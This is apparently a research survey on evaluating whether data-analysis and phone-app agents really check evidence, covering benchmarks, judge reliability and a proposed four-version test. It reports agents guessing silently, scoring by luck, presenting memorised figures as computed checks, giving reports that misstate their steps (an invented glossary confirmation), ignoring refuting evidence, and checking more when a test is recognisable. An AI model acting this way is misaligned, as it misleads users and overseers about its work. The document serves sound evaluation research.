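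*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that analyse data, uses the term *silent failure* for a run that ends without an error but gives a wrong result. A lucky guess is even harder to detect because the result is correct. Partial credit can also hide guessing. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, some agents earned high partial scores on incomplete and ambiguous requests by guessing some of the missing details, although they completed none of the tasks.

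### Right answers without the data

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), which presents a system for running data-analysis benchmarks in a common format, tested how much scores depend on the data by withholding the data files from three benchmarks. Accuracy dropped by an average of 86.8% on DAEval, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. If these are relative drops, as the wording suggests, the agents kept about 13%, 56% and 60% of their accuracy, so on the last two benchmarks an agent could have reached more than half of its right answers without opening a file. Chance explains part of this, since QRData has many multiple-choice questions, while DAEval often asks for exact figures.

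One QRData question asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which an agent can guess from the name. Another asks which group in an acupuncture trial had more patients free of pain after 24 hours. The agent searched for the data file, found none, and recognised the trial as a textbook example. It then wrote a program containing the numbers it remembered (10 of 43 patients and 2 of 46), had Python calculate the percentages, and gave the right answer. Someone who only counted executed programs would record this as a check, even though the agent had no data to check its numbers against.

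Nie and colleagues removed every question that at least three of five models answered correctly without the files. On QRData, this lowered scores by up to about 21% in relative terms, with the largest drops among small open models. Some guessable questions remain after filtering. If five models guess independently between two options, at least three will be right half the time, so half of such questions stay in. The filter also tends to keep questions whose obvious answer is wrong. These are useful for testing whether an agent checks, but accuracy on them will understate how well guessing works on ordinary questions.

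### What the record of an agent's steps shows

The record of a run, with each tool call and its result, can settle four questions that the final answer can't:

1. Did the agent make a relevant check before it made the claim?
2. Could the result of the check have changed the answer?
3. Did the answer follow the result?
4. Does the agent's report match the record?

In the five invented runs below, the user means shipped late and the agent answers 120, so all five get full marks for accuracy.

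| What the agent did | Relevant check first | Could change the answer | Answer followed the result | Report matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted late shipments and answered | No | – | – | Yes |
| Looked at the dates of three orders first | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Opened the old report, saw 18%, and used shipping dates anyway | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opened the old report, saw 12%, and said that a glossary confirmed the definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
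| Opened the old report, saw 12%, and gave that as its reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can settle the second question by rerunning the agent's check on copies of the folder in which the company uses a different definition, and comparing the results.

*EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that receive images of a user's first-person view and choose items on websites for that user. Its annotators reviewed 78 successful runs by four models, reading each record only up to the point where the agent selected the item it kept. They recorded whether a reply from the user or other evidence had identified the item by then, or whether at least two plausible items remained, which would make the success a lucky guess.

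*DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on the same question with and without misleading documents. In one run with misleading documents, GPT-5.4 gave a false answer after four searches, although those searches had returned a record that refuted it. Without the misleading documents, it searched eight times and answered correctly.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) measured such failures on a larger scale. Its agents did scientific tasks ranging from running simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Evidence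 that refuted a belief led the agent to change its mind in only 26% of the runs. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and current models may do better.

The agents left evidence unused most often in routine workflows (82% of runs), where they succeeded most reliably, and least often in tasks that called for testing hypotheses (60%). Many results in a routine workflow probably just confirm that a step ran, so ignoring them does little harm. A better measure would count only results that bear on an open question. In *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of business planning problems, annotators do this by marking the important uncertainties that an agent could have investigated, then checking whether the agent formed a hypothesis about each one, tested it with an experiment, and made a change based on the result.

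### How far to trust a model as judge

People can't read thousands of such records, so most studies have a model assign the labels and compare a sample with human ones. The share of matching labels can mislead when one label is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, a person found no fault with the simulated user in 90 of 100 conversations. A model judge agreed with the person in 77 of the 100, but κ was only 0.14. A judge that never found a fault would have agreed with the person in 90, with a κ of 0.

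Judges do best when they compare a run with a concrete criterion, such as whether a reservation is for the right number of people. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) used such criteria for phone tasks, and *DAComp* (Lei, Meng et al., 2025) used them for data-analysis reports. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, also tried a judge that works step by step. The judge in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had the subtler task of deciding what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it.

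| Study | What the judge decided | κ, model and human | κ, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether a run met each criterion | 0.89 | – |
| Lei and colleagues | Whether a report met each criterion | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| *iOSWorld* | Whether a run met each criterion | 0.69 | – |
| *iOSWorld* | Success, judged step by step | 0.51–0.61 | – |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What became of a disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

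The last row suggests that the model isn't always the cause of low agreement, because two experts with the same instructions did hardly better. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of agents, four experts reached a κ of only 0.40 on one label, while the model agreed with their majority vote at 0.71. Several human labels per run are therefore worth collecting when the distinction is fine, as it probably is for whether an answer "followed" a result. Ríos-García and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on 95.7% of their labels, but the comparison covered only 25 runs and the figure doesn't correct for chance.

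It is also hard to place an event at the right step. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, but on only 80.7% of judgements about which step was responsible. Time stamps in the log are a safer way to determine whether a check came before a claim than a judge's opinion.

A lenient judge also makes models look more alike. Suppose a judge recognises a share $s$ of the runs with a real check and wrongly credits a share $f$ of the others. If the true rate of checking is $\pi$, the measured rate is

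$$m=s\pi+f(1-\pi).$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, a model that checks in 30% of runs appears to check in 41%, and one that checks in 60% appears to check in 62%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. The developer can estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample with human labels and recover the true rate from the apparent rate $m$ as $(m-f)/(s-f)$. The sample should include runs by each model, since a judge may be more lenient towards one model's writing style than another's.

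### A benchmark that scores inferring and asking

*iPrefBench* comes close to measuring the whole habit. It gives agents 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent sees a log of 3,051 events from a fictional user's life. The log shows which restaurant is the usual one, but only the user knows the time and the party size.

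Like Dutta and colleagues, the benchmark's developers penalise both missing and needless questions. They count the share of user-only details that the agent asked about, and the share of its questions that concerned such a detail for the first time. These are the results for five of the seven agents:

| Agent | Whole task right | Details in the log right | User-only details right | User-only details asked about | Questions that were needed |
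|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, so most failures came from choosing the wrong details. Some correct details also seem to have been lucky guesses. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the details only the user could supply right but asked about only 15.9%. That gap is large, though approximate because the two figures are averaged slightly differently. It appeared even though Ning and colleagues had tried to choose details that differed from the app's defaults.

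They also distinguish two ways of failing to ask. In a *silent guess*, the agent notices that a detail is missing and picks a value. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered in its reasoning whether to ask before settling on a guess. In a *silent default*, the agent never notices the missing detail. For example, one agent booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had filled in.

Adding a separate step for questions before the task began raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. The model then asked about 85.0% of the details only the user could provide, up from 25.7%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. By contrast, when Qwen3.8-27B was given more of the log, it inferred more details correctly and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also asked about fewer of the details only the user could provide (21.2%, down from 33.6%).

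In the main tests, the agent receives the full log at the start. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can use records and recognize when they are insufficient, but not whether it would look for them.

### Four versions of one question

One way to test whether an agent checks the available data is to change the data while keeping the question the same. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) uses four versions of each of 40 reading questions. The first supplies a passage with the answer, the second adds irrelevant passages, the third removes the answer, and the fourth includes a passage that contradicts the answer. A model should answer the first two, decline the third, and point out the conflict in the fourth. The main score is the share of questions for which the model responds correctly to all four versions.

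Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.8% of answerable versions correctly with each of two prompts. But it handled all four versions properly for 50% of the questions with the simpler prompt and for only 15% with the prompt that told it to classify the evidence first. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.0% and 87.5%. The study is small, but the Qwen result shows that prompts with equal accuracy on answerable versions can differ widely in how often the model handles all four versions properly.

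Other studies alter the evidence in similar ways. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) edits pictures so that the expected answer becomes wrong, then counts how many errors match that answer. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps its answer when the evidence is only reworded, and whether it changes its answer or declines to answer when an edit removes the support. Its trained agent kept its answer 92.2% of the time when the evidence was only reworded.

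A test of checking could combine these designs. As a proposal, each question would come in four versions:

| Version | Request | Old report in the folder | Full marks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data favour A | How many orders were late? | Shows 12% | 120 |
| Data favour B | How many orders were late? | Shows 18% | 180 |
| Data settle nothing | How many orders were late? | None | Asking what "late" means, or a flagged guess that names another reading |
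| Unambiguous | How many orders shipped after the required date? | None | 120, without a question |

The first three versions differ only in the data, and the last two only in the wording. An agent gets half a mark if it reaches the right answer after asking a question it could have answered from the data or the request. Any other response gets no marks, including silently committing to an answer in the third version.

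Three hypothetical models behave differently. The first always counts shipping dates and says nothing more. The second always asks. The third opens the old report 90% of the time and otherwise assumes shipping dates. When the data don't settle the question, the third model asks or flags its guess 80% of the time. It also asks a needless question in 10% of the unambiguous cases.

| Model | Favour A | Favour B | Settle nothing | Unambiguous | Average | Full marks on all four |
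|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Always asks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0% |
| Checks | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 65% |

The 65% figure assumes the third model's lapses are independent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If a benchmark contained only the first and last versions and graded final answers, all three models would score 100%, as long as the user answered the second model's questions.

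The first two versions also give an estimate of how often an answer depends on the data:

$$D=P(\text{answers 120}\mid\text{data favour A})-P(\text{answers 120}\mid\text{data favour B}).$$

For the model that follows its default, $D=1-1=0$. For the model that checks, $D=1-0.1=0.9$, which equals the fraction of the time it opens the report. Calculating $D$ doesn't require reading the log, and a query made for show doesn't raise it. The estimate also works for a model whose default is delivery dates.

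The half-mark penalty for a needless question is arbitrary, and it affects the ranking. If the penalty were only a tenth of a mark, the model that always asks would average 0.925 and the one that checks would average 0.9225. Anyone who runs this test should therefore publish all four scores. They should also use plenty of questions, because with only 100, the 65% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

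### Threats to such a test

A model may check more carefully because it recognises a test. A folder that contains one table, one report and one undefined word looks like an exercise. The instructions can also reveal the purpose, as Stoisser and colleagues' permissive prompt seems to have done. Developers can reduce the problem by placing the evidence among many ordinary files and not mentioning ambiguity in the prompt. They can also compare the results with logs of real work. If a model opens the relevant records in 90% of test runs but in only 40% of similar requests from customers, the test score overstates how often it checks in real work.

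The model remembered the answer to the acupuncture trial, which it can't do if the test uses invented companies. But a model trained on similar folders may have learned only to open anything called "old report". The test should therefore vary the evidence and include some kinds, such as saved queries, that are kept out of the training data.

The answer key can also be wrong, or reflect one person's reading of the task. Nie and colleagues list several agent errors that look more like differences of interpretation. One task says to delete the passengers without a recorded cabin and to fill in missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". The agent used the median of everyone in the table, 28. The answer key used the median of the passengers left after the deletion, 36, though the wording supports the agent's reading at least as well.

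In another task, an agent had to compare gene activity in blood and lung tissue, but the data contained no cells labelled as blood. The agent used cells from lymph nodes instead, while the experts who wrote the answer key had used the spleen, a common substitute. The best response would have been to report that blood was missing, but the benchmark accepted only a number.

DAComp's scoring accepts several valid methods per task, about 13 on average. This avoids penalizing a reasonable choice, but it can't show whether the agent chose what a particular user wanted. In the four-version test, the data determine the right answer to the first two versions, so the annotator's preference matters less. People still have to decide whether a request is ambiguous, and *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reports that existing datasets are inconsistent about this. It calls a question ambiguous only if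 some of its valid answers can't all be right under one interpretation, so "Name a play by Shakespeare" is not ambiguous even though it has many valid answers. Independent readers can catch mistakes in the versions before any model is tested on them. Two people who reviewed all 160 of Deswal's examples without knowing the intended labels agreed almost perfectly on what a model should do (κ = 0.99).

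Simulated users are often too helpful. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, an agent that asks for clarification on an incomplete task receives the entire original goal, so a vague question works as well as a precise one. The simulated user in iPrefBench answers only what the agent asks, and 96.6% of the replies that Ning and colleagues inspected were faithful to the user's profile and volunteered nothing. People rather than models should make such inspections, because the model judge in MM-ToolSandBox was very poor at spotting a simulated user's faults.

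The four-version test depends less on the simulated user, because it can score a question as soon as the agent asks it. But a simulated user doesn't lose patience, so a developer would have to learn from real users how many marks to deduct for a needless question.
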